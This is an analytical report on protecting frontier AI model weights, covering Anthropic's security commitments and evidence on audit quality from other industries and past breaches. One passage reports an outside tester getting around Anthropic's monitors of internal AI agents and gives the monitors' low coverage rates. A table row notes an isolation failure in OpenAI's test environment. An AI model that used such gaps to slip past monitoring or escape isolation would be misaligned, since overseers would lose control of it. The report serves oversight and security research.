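Anthropic has published the most about weight security of the five, so its documents best show how much readers can learn from a company's own account. It applies its ASL-3 protections to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. State programmes were in scope only if they used broad, untargeted techniques.

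ASL-3 is easily confused with RAND's SL3, but the two treat insiders differently. In May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers (Anthropic, 2026). Before that it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the revision minor. RAND, however, defines SL3 as likely to stop insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. How far short depends on whom Anthropic considers sophisticated. ASL-3 presumably still covers an angry employee who copies a file, but it may not cover a system administrator who knows how to hide the copying.

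Version 2.2 also called for something close to an ordinary audit. Anthropic had to plan for independent validation of its threat analysis, an audit of a sample of its controls, and regular attack tests by renowned outside experts. It promised to share the findings with its management but did not promise to publish them.

Anthropic had described the planned controls in October 2024, in a list that it called non-binding. Access to the weights would be temporary and would need authorisation from several people. Anthropic also planned to set up fake weight files as traps and to sweep its offices for listening devices. It said that many of the measures were already in place. The security programme would be aligned with ISO 27001. Alignment is weaker than a certificate covering the weights, because no outsider has to check it.

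### The policy rewrite of February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it promises to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears only among the recommendations for the industry, for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons or automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally. Google DeepMind attached a similar condition to SL4, so neither company promises on its own to stop a foreign intelligence agency.

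Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Applied to theft, this argument is strongest when several companies have equally capable models, because a spy agency that fails to steal one can try another. It is much weaker for a developer whose model is clearly ahead, because the agency cannot steal an equivalent elsewhere.

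Anthropic's new policy includes outside review, but that review may not cover security. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and must obtain a full external review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, a stricter rule than in most security audits, where the assessor depends on the company for fees. But Anthropic requires them to have expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities, not in securing computer systems. In a separate yearly review, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether they worked.

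One early outside review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), examined Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. After seeing non-public material, METR publicly concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. The review did not cover weight security, which took up about two pages near the end of the same report.

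### Ten controls and six hidden caveats

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, lists ten controls that protect its model weights, according to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). They include limits on how much data can leave the network, approval by two people for access to the weights, a rule that only approved programs can run, and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic claims more than FedRAMP High requires on two-person approval.

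Anthropic's limit on outgoing data is a weaker version of the hardware cap in the SL5 draft. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that in February 2026 Anthropic enforced the limit in the network, whereas SL4 calls for hardware enforcement. Intruders who took control of the network equipment might be able to raise the limit before copying the weights.

Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls and did not reveal which six. The redactions are defensible because a list of exceptions would help a thief find weak points. But the public cannot rule out, for example, that some engineers are exempt from two-person approval. Anthropic promises to share its final, unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version misled readers. However, they could not easily prove this to an outsider without disclosing the redacted material.

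In the same report, Anthropic said that ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of zero-days. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar of protecting against them. A company gains little by admitting such a weakness, so the admission is better evidence than the claim to be "highly protected". It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's competitors, whose defences Anthropic cannot inspect.

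An outside tester from METR spent three weeks trying to get around the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The monitors check only 25 percent of the coding agents' most consequential actions and 0.2 percent of most other internal traffic involving tool use. These gaps also matter for protecting weights, because agents with access to sensitive systems are a kind of insider.

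Anthropic's plans suggest how far it has to go to protect its weights from state attackers. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks, which the SL5 draft depends on, would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. Its original goal, listed in *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026), also included matching physical security, but the company put most of its effort into measuring how much isolation would slow its staff.

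### Where the SL3 claim comes from

*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier companies' security as "broadly equivalent" to SL3, which RAND defines as likely able to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Its footnote to that claim gives RAND's definition but cites no audit, attack test or interview. The essay also describes recent lapses at Anthropic as signs of a low baseline of security, which is hard to reconcile with an SL3 rating.

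The Financial Times report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 relies on two unnamed people. The third possible origin is Anthropic's claim about ASL-3, which is easy to misread as a claim about SL3 because the names are similar, although it excludes sophisticated insiders. Some writers also discuss SL3 as a target. For instance, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that SL3 is the appropriate level for current models because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. That argument is not evidence that any company has reached SL3.

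None of these sources describes an outside assessment against a list of SL3 controls. RAND published its list only in August 2026. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), researchers from METR, Apollo Research, several universities and other organisations write that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' security claims are accurate. SL3 is therefore an informed guess for OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably too high. There is not even an anonymous source for Google, Meta or xAI.

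The evidence that developers fall short of SL4 is firmer. The essay, the newspaper's sources and Anthropic all agree that they do, though Anthropic had a commercial reason to say otherwise. A regulator can reasonably assume that a determined intelligence agency could steal weights from either company, but should be much less sure that either could stop a criminal gang from doing so.

### Embedded evaluators

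The newest pledges could give outsiders more access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, as the news agency ANI reported that month. Anthropic says these evaluators would get deeper access to "models and internal information" than outside evaluators usually do. Internal information could include security records, but Anthropic's description does not mention information security. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support such evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.

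Evaluators chosen from the groups that already test models may lack the skills to judge a network's defences. Gomez and colleagues warn that giving auditors technical information makes them more useful but increases the danger of a leak, and an embedded evaluator is one more person whom a foreign agency could recruit. Companies could limit the security risk by letting evaluators who check weight security see access logs, network diagrams and audit reports, but not open the weight files.

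## Inspection records, experiments and statistics on audit quality

Outsiders can read few of the reports behind frontier developers' certificates, so most evidence on how well security audits work comes from other industries. Government inspectors have independently checked organisations that claimed to comply. Researchers have planted faults to see whether assessors find them, or changed who pays the auditor. Other researchers have compared audit opinions with records of breaches.

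### What RAND learned from eight regimes

Mitch and colleagues compared American security regimes for RAND to find lessons for AI. They write that they examined seven regimes, but they list eight: chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear power stations, contractors' classified work, sensitive but unclassified defence information, cloud services for federal agencies, health records and payment cards. In early 2025 they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, mainly about where AI developers need help. Relatively few of the interviewees worked at AI companies at the time. The findings on audits therefore rest mostly on earlier government reports and studies of each regime.

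Their clearest finding is that organisations comply less when nobody independent checks them. They also found that regimes work less well when the overseer lacks legal power, staff or technical skill. On the electric grid, some companies did not fully follow the industry's voluntary standards, and in 2005 Congress gave the industry body power to penalise them. Requirements can also become outdated. Reviewers found in 2020 that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants in more than ten years, so even an inspector who applied it perfectly would have been checking defences against attacks from a decade earlier.

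Mitch and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about "which approaches yield the most robust security outcomes", because too little is public about how secure the covered organisations are. Their high-to-low security ratings of their own four models for regulating AI are therefore judgements rather than measurements. The missing data matters most for the regime covering contractors who hold classified information, because it is the closest to protecting weights from foreign spies. One security manager told them that this regime's detailed rules were easy to understand and follow, but that is not evidence that the rules stop spies.

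### Defence contractors who vouched for themselves

The Pentagon at first let contractors attest to their own compliance with its cybersecurity requirements. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of contractors. Mitch and colleagues report that these contractors had not consistently put the required controls in place. Some lacked multifactor authentication, and others handled software flaws badly or left sensitive government information poorly protected.

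The missing safeguards are basic. Without multifactor authentication, a criminal who steals one employee's password may be able to log in as that employee, so these contractors were exposed to the weaker attackers on RAND's scale as well as to states. The inspector general examined only a small sample, so the audit cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole defence industry. But it shows that a signed statement of compliance can be wrong about things an assessor could check in an afternoon. The public record of the audit from the inspector general's office (DoD OIG) lists two recommendations as still open. One is for the department to change its policy for all systems that hold its information, including those that contractors own.

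The Pentagon's remedy was to send in outside assessors under CMMC. But outside certification is on hold, so the scheme's first year has produced mainly scores that contractors gave themselves. The 2019 audit undermined this kind of evidence. The $13 million settlement with two contractors in November 2026 is a reminder that such scores can be wrong, but a single settlement isn't enough to estimate how often they are.

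Frontier developers have far more money and security staff than most defence contractors, and Mitch and colleagues found that small companies struggle most with these requirements. So a regulator should not assume that frontier developers fail as often as defence contractors do. Still, in Europe, California and New York, officials will learn about weight security mainly from what the developers tell them.

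### Health-care audits that checked very little

The US law on patient records, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers more than a million health-care providers, insurers and related organisations. In the early years, the health department relied mostly on these organisations' own assessments and usually audited only after a complaint or a breach. When it began to audit a sample without waiting for either, it found widespread failures. According to its report on the 2016 and 2017 audits, only about one in seven of the providers and insurers it checked had substantially met the requirement to analyse the risks to patients' electronic records.

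The department never had enough staff to follow this up across the industry. According to Mitch and colleagues, its investigative staff fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 and at one point numbered only 60, while complaints and breaches rose sharply. With a million organisations to cover, 60 investigators is one for about every 17,000.

The audits also covered only eight of the law's 180 requirements, the department's inspector general reported in 2024. Two of the eight concerned administrative safeguards for security, such as risk analysis, and none concerned technical or physical safeguards. A hospital could have passed without anyone checking who could open its patient database. In an equally narrow audit of a frontier developer, auditors might confirm that it had written a security policy and trained its staff without checking where the copies of the weights were.

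Unlike the health department, a regulator of frontier AI would have only a few companies to inspect, so with 60 investigators it could assign several to each developer year-round. But the investigators would need to know how training clusters work, and developers are competing for people with that knowledge.

### FedRAMP's growth and what the agencies reported

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reviewed FedRAMP more than once. According to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), the number of FedRAMP authorisations at 24 major agencies rose by about 60 percent between July 2019 and April 2023. Some agencies also reported using cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorised. Mitch and colleagues attribute such workarounds partly to delays in approving new providers. GAO also reported that the White House budget office had still not fully carried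 out an earlier recommendation to monitor whether agencies used the programme. Estimates of the cost of an authorisation varied widely, and the actual cost was unknown.

These numbers measure how much agencies use FedRAMP, and would be the same if the authorised services were no safer than others. An earlier GAO review asked agencies about security directly, and almost half of the 24 said the programme had improved the security of their data. However, these were the opinions of officials who had chosen the services. GAO also checked selected agencies' paperwork, including whether security plans contained the required information and whether test reports summarised their results. A good assessment requires a complete security plan, but a spy can still steal data from a service that has one.

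A regulator who makes FedRAMP High a condition for storing weights should expect a similar queue. A service can wait months for approval, but a developer has the weights on its disks as soon as training ends. Any delay would leave the newest model unassessed while it is most valuable to a thief.

### Thirty-five flaws in a fake online shop

Inspection records usually don't show what inspectors missed. Measuring that requires knowing in advance what they should find. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with known flaws and paid commercial scanning services to certify it.

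Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard require every business that handles card payments to meet a common security standard. Very large merchants need an on-site audit by a qualified assessor. Most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire and pass a quarterly scan, in which an approved company tests their website over the internet. Merchants need these results to keep their accounts with their banks.

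Rahaman and colleagues put 35 flaws into the fake shop, which ran on software that real shops use. A scanner could find 29 of the flaws from outside, and the rules require the owner to fix 26 of those before certification. The other six, such as storing card numbers without encryption, could not be detected from outside. The researchers ordered a scan with every flaw in place, fixed only what the scanning company required, ordered another scan, and counted the flaws still present when the shop passed. They tested six services, four of them on the card industry's approved list.

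| Scanner | Listed price | On the approved list | Flaws reported, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 1 and 4, which share technology | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners certified an online shop that still had serious flaws. After the strictest one passed it, the shop had seven flaws left, all of which the rules require the owner to fix. It sent customers' login details without encryption, for example, and an attacker could type database commands into its login forms. Price was a poor guide to quality, since the $495 service ran on the same technology as the $2,995 one.

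The scanners failed in two ways that call for different remedies. Sometimes they did not detect the flaw. None of them found the weakness in the login forms, although they sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, partly to look for such flaws. Four general website scanners did little better on the flaws the card-industry scanners missed. Flaws of this type are hard to find from outside, and better tools would help.

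At other times the scanners detected the flaw and passed the shop anyway. All six detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the industry's guidelines treat as an automatic failure. Only two made the owner fix it, and the other four reported it as minor. Better tools would not have changed that result. Five of the six services broke the guidelines by letting such failures through.

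Rahaman and colleagues then used their own scanner, designed not to disrupt live businesses, on 1,203 real websites that took card payments. On 86 percent of the sites, it found at least one flaw that the owner should have been required to fix, and on 43 percent it found two or more. The most common flaw, found on 63 percent of sites, was a failure to check that scripts loaded from other companies' sites had not been altered. More serious flaws were less common, with about 14 percent of sites sending sensitive information without encryption and 5 percent leaving a database port open to the internet. The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed their required scans, because merchants need a pass to keep working with their banks, but they did not see the certificates. Some of the flaws could also have remained because banks never read the scan reports.

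This 2019 study is strong evidence about cheap, automated scans, but it did not cover on-site audits, which are closer to what a frontier developer would undergo. Mitch and colleagues cite only this study when they write that "independent evaluations" found weaknesses in card-industry scanning. An outside scan would also reveal little about weights, because a developer normally keeps the files on internal machines that the scanner cannot reach. Similarly, a scanner can automatically check only 31 of the 340 questions (about 9 percent) in the self-assessment questionnaire for merchants that store card data. For the rest, the bank depends largely on the merchant's honesty and competence.

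The card-industry experiment's method would transfer to audits of AI developers better than its numbers would. A regulator could build a small mock cluster with a dummy weight file, leave a stray copy on a research server, keep a former employee's account active, and see which audit firms find the problems. The card industry already requires companies to pass a test of this kind before it approves their scanners, and all four approved services in the experiment had presumably done so. After reading the results, the industry's standards council told Rahaman and colleagues that it keeps changing its tests to stop companies from gaming them. A regulator would also have to keep changing its test, or audit firms would learn where the dummy file usually is.

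### Who pays the auditor

A scanning company that fails too many shops may lose them to a more lenient competitor. The card industry's council told the researchers that it warns or removes scanning companies based on feedback from their customers. But a shop that wants a certificate has little reason to complain that it was easy to get. Under ISO 27001, SOC 2 and the new Illinois law, the audited company also hires the auditor, so audits of how developers protect model weights could have the same conflict of interest.

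A field experiment in Gujarat, India, measured how much this conflict can matter. Industrial plants in the state had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator to randomly divide 473 plants into two groups for two years. Plants in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the other group and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

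Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59 percent. The auditors' readings clustered just under the legal limit, which is hard to explain as carelessness. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution in response.

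The experiment is good evidence that auditors respond to how they are chosen, paid and checked, but weaker evidence about payment alone, because the researchers changed several things at once. Large accounting firms that audit security have a licence and a reputation to lose, which may make them more careful than pollution auditors, but their judgements are harder to check. An engineer can repeat a smokestack reading and compare the two numbers, whereas two honest assessors may disagree about whether a developer's replacement for a listed safeguard is just as good. Repeat checks would work best for exact requirements, such as how many copies of the weights exist and whether two people approved each access.

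Assigning auditors at random creates a security risk for model weights that it did not create for smokestack emissions. If many audit firms take turns, more people will see a developer's network diagrams and lists of weaknesses, and a foreign intelligence agency will have more people to try to recruit. A regulator could limit this risk by drawing at random from a short list of vetted firms, and could pay them from a levy on the developers.

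### Audit opinions and breaches at listed companies

Statistical studies test whether organisations with good audits have fewer breaches. American accounting law gives researchers an unusual chance to test this, because the same companies have both a self-assessment and an audit each year. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandal at Enron, required managers of listed companies to report on their internal controls and, under a separate section, required outside auditors to give an opinion on the controls over financial reporting.

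*The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) matched these reports with 213 publicly reported breaches at 184 companies on the two main US stock exchanges, over roughly a decade from 2005. Auditors had found the controls ineffective in every case of payment-card fraud and in about a third of breaches by insiders, but had called them effective in 88 percent of breaches involving a portable device, such as a lost or stolen laptop. The auditors' opinions were also poor at identifying the weaknesses behind hacking and malware, the category closest to a theft of weights over a network.

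The perfect score for card fraud rests on very few cases. Only 12 of the 388 breaches in Westland's full collection, which includes companies outside the two exchanges, were of that type. By 2009 only about 2 percent of auditors' opinions were adverse, so if a third of the companies with insider breaches had one, their auditors had probably noticed real problems with the controls. That inference is much weaker if the opinion came after the breach, because an auditor who reads about a theft in the news will look harder at the controls. Westland set out to test for this, and concludes that the strength of a company's controls is likely to be a significant factor in whether it has a breach.

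The study also supports the inspectors' view of self-assessment. Westland found that outside auditors' opinions were about three times as informative about breaches as managers' own reports, and auditors often found weaknesses that managers had not recognised. He cites earlier research in which outside auditors detected about three quarters of the control weaknesses that companies had left unfixed.

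Westland's estimates of the effect on breaches are small. An adverse opinion from the outside auditor was associated with about 8.5 percent more breaches, and a management report of effective controls with 2.88 percent fewer. A total of 213 breaches is too few to estimate differences of this size precisely. Even between two equally large groups of companies facing the same risk, the probability of a gap larger than 8.5 percent would be more than one half. Westland's models extrapolate to a larger population, so his estimates depend heavily on the models' assumptions.

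Adverse opinions also became rarer, falling from 16.9 percent in 2004 to about 2 percent in 2009. Westland suggests that companies may have improved their controls, or that their staff may have learned how to convince the auditors. He also cites research on companies that later had to correct their accounts, most of which had earlier claimed that their controls were effective. After a correction, companies that had admitted weaknesses beforehand were more likely to be sued and to lose managers, so their honesty may have hurt them. A developer that reports a gap in its weight security to an Illinois auditor would face a similar risk if the weights were later stolen.

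All of this evidence concerns reported breaches. Westland gives industry estimates that only 3 to 30 percent of breaches become public, and notes that the best hackers often work for states and may never be detected. His data therefore provides some evidence about insiders, criminals and lost laptops, but almost none about intelligence agencies. In addition, Sarbanes-Oxley auditors look for errors in the accounts, so they could reasonably approve the controls of a company whose research files were badly protected.

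### Careful companies choose to get certified

A study of ISO 27001 certificates and breaches would also face the problem that companies choose whether to seek a certificate. The British government has promoted its own basic certificate, Cyber Essentials, by saying that organisations with its controls in place make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. The controls probably prevent some break-ins, but organisations that adopt them are likely to be careful in other ways too, and might have made few claims without the certificate.

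A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Imagine 1,000 careful companies with a 2 percent chance of a breach each year and 1,000 careless ones with a 6 percent chance. Suppose that 800 of the careful companies and 200 of the careless ones get a certificate, and that the certificate has no effect at all:

- The 1,000 certified companies have 800 × 0.02 + 200 × 0.06 = 28 breaches a year.
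- The 1,000 uncertified companies have 200 × 0.02 + 800 × 0.06 = 52 breaches a year.

The certified companies suffer little more than half as many breaches as the others, although the certificate did nothing. A useful certificate can also look worthless, either because companies with valuable data attract both more attackers and more customers who demand certificates, or because companies with good monitoring notice breaches that others miss. Researchers can adjust for a company's size and industry, but they can rarely see how careful it is.

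Rules that require only some companies to be audited help with this problem. Card companies require on-site audits of merchants with more than six million transactions a year, and generally do not require them below one million. Merchants just above a threshold are probably not otherwise more careful than those just below it, so a difference in their breach rates would be better evidence that audits help. The Illinois law also has a threshold, at $500 million of revenue, but only a few frontier developers are near it.

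### Five developers, three years and no known theft

One way to try to avoid these problems is to look at the frontier developers' own record. If five of them had each gone three years with no known theft of their most valuable weights, their combined record would be 15 developer-years, which sounds reassuring.

Call the yearly chance of a theft at each developer *p*, and assume for now that it is the same for all five, that thefts are independent of one another, and that somebody notices every theft. The chance of getting through all 15 developer-years without one is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 15 times. Statisticians often treat a risk as ruled out, at 95 percent confidence, if it would have produced so clean a record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest risk that survives this test is the solution of:

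(1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.05

1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.82

*p* ≈ 0.18

The clean record is therefore consistent with a yearly risk of up to about 18 percent for each developer. At that rate, a developer would have a 45 percent chance of losing its weights within three years, and there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of the five lost them in any given year. The true risk may be far lower, but the record is too short to show that. The five developers would need about 60 years without a theft to rule out a yearly risk above 1 percent.

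The most generous assumption is that someone notices every theft. If some go unnoticed, the record rules out even less.

| Share of thefts that somebody would notice | Highest yearly risk that fits the clean record |
|---|---|
| All | 18% |
| Three in four | 24% |
| Half | 36% |
| One in four | 72% |
| One in six, or fewer | No limit |

Criminals often reveal their thefts, so one of the upper rows is a fair guess for them. If developers would notice fewer than one in six thefts by an intelligence agency, 15 developer-years without a known theft are compatible with an agency stealing from every developer every year.

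The five developers are not fully independent either. They buy similar chips, use some of the same software and rent machines from a few cloud providers, so a single flaw could expose several of them. In the extreme case, an attacker who could steal from one could steal from all of them, and the record would amount to three observations, one per year. The highest risk that fits the record would then be 63 percent, even if somebody noticed every theft.

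Showing that audits reduce thefts would take far longer than measuring the risk of theft. If an excellent audit cut the yearly risk from 10 percent to 5 percent, a researcher would need more than 400 developer-years with the audit, and as many without it, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of confidence. Five developers would take well over a century to accumulate that much data, and some of them would have to go unaudited the whole time.

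## Breaches at organisations that held certificates

Nobody has enough data on stolen weights to measure what audits prevent, but investigators and reporters have described some individual breaches in detail. The table covers five, none of which is a known theft of a frontier model's weights. For each, it summarises which certificate or authorisation was in force, whether it covered the breached system, whether a listed control failed, whether an assessor could have noticed, and whether a stricter audit would have helped.

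| Incident | Certificate or authorisation | Breached system in scope? | Did a listed control fail? | Could an assessor have seen it? | Would a stricter audit have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email, 2023 | FedRAMP | The email service was; the system that held the stolen key may not have been | The rules on keys were too loose to say | The old key, yes; the theft, no | Probably |
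| SolarWinds, 2020 | Federal security rules at the agencies; unclear at SolarWinds | The agencies' networks were | The update rule worked as written | Not at the agencies | Only if it covered the supplier or outgoing traffic |
| OpenAI messages, 2023 | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown | Only if it covered staff systems |
| Claude Mythos access, 2026 | Unclear | The supplier's systems probably were not | Apparently, control of accounts | Perhaps | Only if it covered suppliers |
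| Hugging Face, 2026 | SOC 2 at Hugging Face; none known for OpenAI's test environment | Unclear | Isolation failed at OpenAI | Only by trying to get out | Yes, if it included such a test |

### A seven-year-old key at Microsoft

In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. Investigators believe the group works for the Chinese government. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. According to the investigative news organisation ProPublica, the hackers had got into GCC, a version of Microsoft's cloud for government customers that FedRAMP had authorised.

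The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US panel of officials and private experts. When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, signed with a secret key, that proves to other services who the person is. The group Storm-0558 had a copy of a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, so it could forge tokens. These should have opened only consumer mailboxes, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let them open business and government mailboxes too. With both, the group could read almost any Exchange Online account in the world.

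Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. But it replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the process contributed to a large outage. It had no alert for old keys. An assessor who asked for a list of active signing keys and their creation dates would have found a key long overdue for replacement.

FedRAMP's rules gave the assessor little reason to ask about the key. SP 800-53 has a control on managing keys, but it leaves the detailed requirements for storing and destroying them blank. The Board concluded that the government's compliance requirements "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". The key may also have been out of scope, because it belonged to the consumer login system, which an assessor could easily leave outside a boundary drawn around a government service.

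The software flaw was harder to find. Microsoft did not know about it, so no document would have mentioned it. To find it, an assessor would have had to sign a token with a consumer key and try to open a government mailbox with that token.

Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when a program fails. It soon realised that it had no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024. Microsoft believes the theft was connected to an intrusion between April and August 2021, when the group used an engineer's account to enter Microsoft's corporate network, but it has no logs to prove this. If the two were connected, retiring the key on schedule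 would have made it useless before the group took it.

A signing key, like model weights, can be stolen by copying it, which leaves the original in place. Microsoft learned of the theft because the thieves used the key on Microsoft's own servers. The State Department noticed the unusual access through an alert its staff had written, which relied on a detailed log available only with a premium licence. A developer would get no comparable warning if a thief ran stolen weights on private machines.

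The Board called the intrusion preventable, and its best evidence is that other cloud companies already had the missing safeguards. Google, for example, recorded the credentials it issued wherever possible, so that it could reject any others. Oracle gave each customer a separate key. The Board recommended that companies replace keys automatically and frequently, log all access to them, and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires. An assessor could check all of this. The Board also asked NIST to update its catalogue, and FedRAMP to re-examine older approvals and hold special reviews in the most serious cases.

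Those changes would have made this attack much harder, but they might not have kept Storm-0558 out. Almost as soon as Microsoft disabled the key, it saw the group sending phishing emails to try to regain access to the same mailboxes. Cyber Safety Review Board members were also troubled by a separate intrusion, disclosed in January 2024, in which Russian intelligence reached Microsoft's corporate email and some of its source code. FedRAMP's approval of a government service would not normally cover a company's own email or code.

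### SolarWinds and the trusted update

In 2020 Russian state hackers stole data from several US agencies, including the Justice Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration. They got in through software from SolarWinds. According to ProPublica, they then exploited a weakness in a Microsoft product that a Microsoft engineer had repeatedly warned about. Microsoft has defended its decision not to fix the weakness earlier.

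The hackers had hidden their code in SolarWinds' network management program while the company was building it. SolarWinds then signed the program and sent it to customers as an ordinary update. Federal agencies must follow controls from SP 800-53, which require them to install security updates promptly. An agency that did so installed the hackers' code, and an assessor who checked its updates would have recorded a pass. Checking the signature would not have revealed the code, because the signature was genuine.

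Blocking outgoing traffic stopped some of these attacks. CISA told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it had seen networks whose firewalls blocked the infected program's connections to the internet, and that the hackers got no further there. Few other case records include failed attacks. An isolated network for model weights uses the same kind of control, which works even when defenders don't know in advance which supplier the hackers will choose.

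SolarWinds had also published a description of its security, much as California now requires frontier developers to do. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company in 2023, alleging that the description was misleading. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 and the commission dropped the rest in 2025, so no court decided whether the description was false.

### A FedRAMP approval despite missing evidence

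FedRAMP's reviewers can doubt a product and still approve it. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that this happened with GCC High, the version of Microsoft's office software for more sensitive government data. Its reporters used internal memos, emails and minutes, and spoke to seven current and former government employees and contractors. The reporting describes how little the government knew when it approved GCC High, but it does not describe a breach of the product.

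The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after an outside assessor had reviewed it. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the service encrypts and decrypts data. They spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, but never got diagrams that satisfied them. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023 and told Microsoft to start again. The Justice Department sided with Microsoft.

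A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024. His team finished reviewing only two of the product's many services, and found basic problems with how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how quickly it fixed them. The team wrote that it had a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP nevertheless authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, largely because agencies already depended on it. FedRAMP attached conditions and warned agencies of unknown risks in an accompanying report.

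Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and never received the team's negative verdict, and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. A former reviewer said that two assessors hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately told FedRAMP they could not get the information they needed. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine. Coalfire did not answer the reporters' questions. The documents are stronger evidence than the anonymous recollections. Even Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP called the team's findings "pretty damning" when a reporter read them to him.

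The assessors could also have missed that engineers in China helped to maintain the system, because the security plan Microsoft gave the Justice Department did not mention it. Microsoft says it told department officials by other means before 2020, but a department employee said officials learned of the arrangement from the press. Microsoft has stopped the practice in government systems. For a developer worried about foreign agencies, who maintains the machines may matter more than how data moves between them.

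The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, says that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. A law that treated FedRAMP approval as proof that weights are safe would therefore go beyond what the approval is meant to show. Regulators could also face the pressure that led to the GCC High decision, because refusing approval is much harder once hospitals and ministries rely on a model.

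### When the audit itself is in doubt

An organisation's staff can also mislead its assessors. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced the indictment of a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture. ProPublica reports that prosecutors accuse her of hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from outside assessors and telling colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which prosecutors have not charged, says it reported the matter to the government itself.

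The 2026 accusations against Delve, a start-up that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, are broader. An anonymous customer made them in March, in DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026). The writer alleged that Delve drafted the auditors' conclusions in advance, gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened, and sent nearly all of them to two audit firms that approved the reports without real testing. The writer also said that their own company received a public web page listing its security measures before it had done any compliance work, and that the page included data-recovery exercises the company never carried out. Delve's price started at $15,000 and fell to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a penetration test included.

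Much of the evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to customers' draft reports. The consultancy Development Corporate relays the accuser's claim that 99.8 percent of 494 SOC 2 reports contained the same standard text, including the same grammatical errors.

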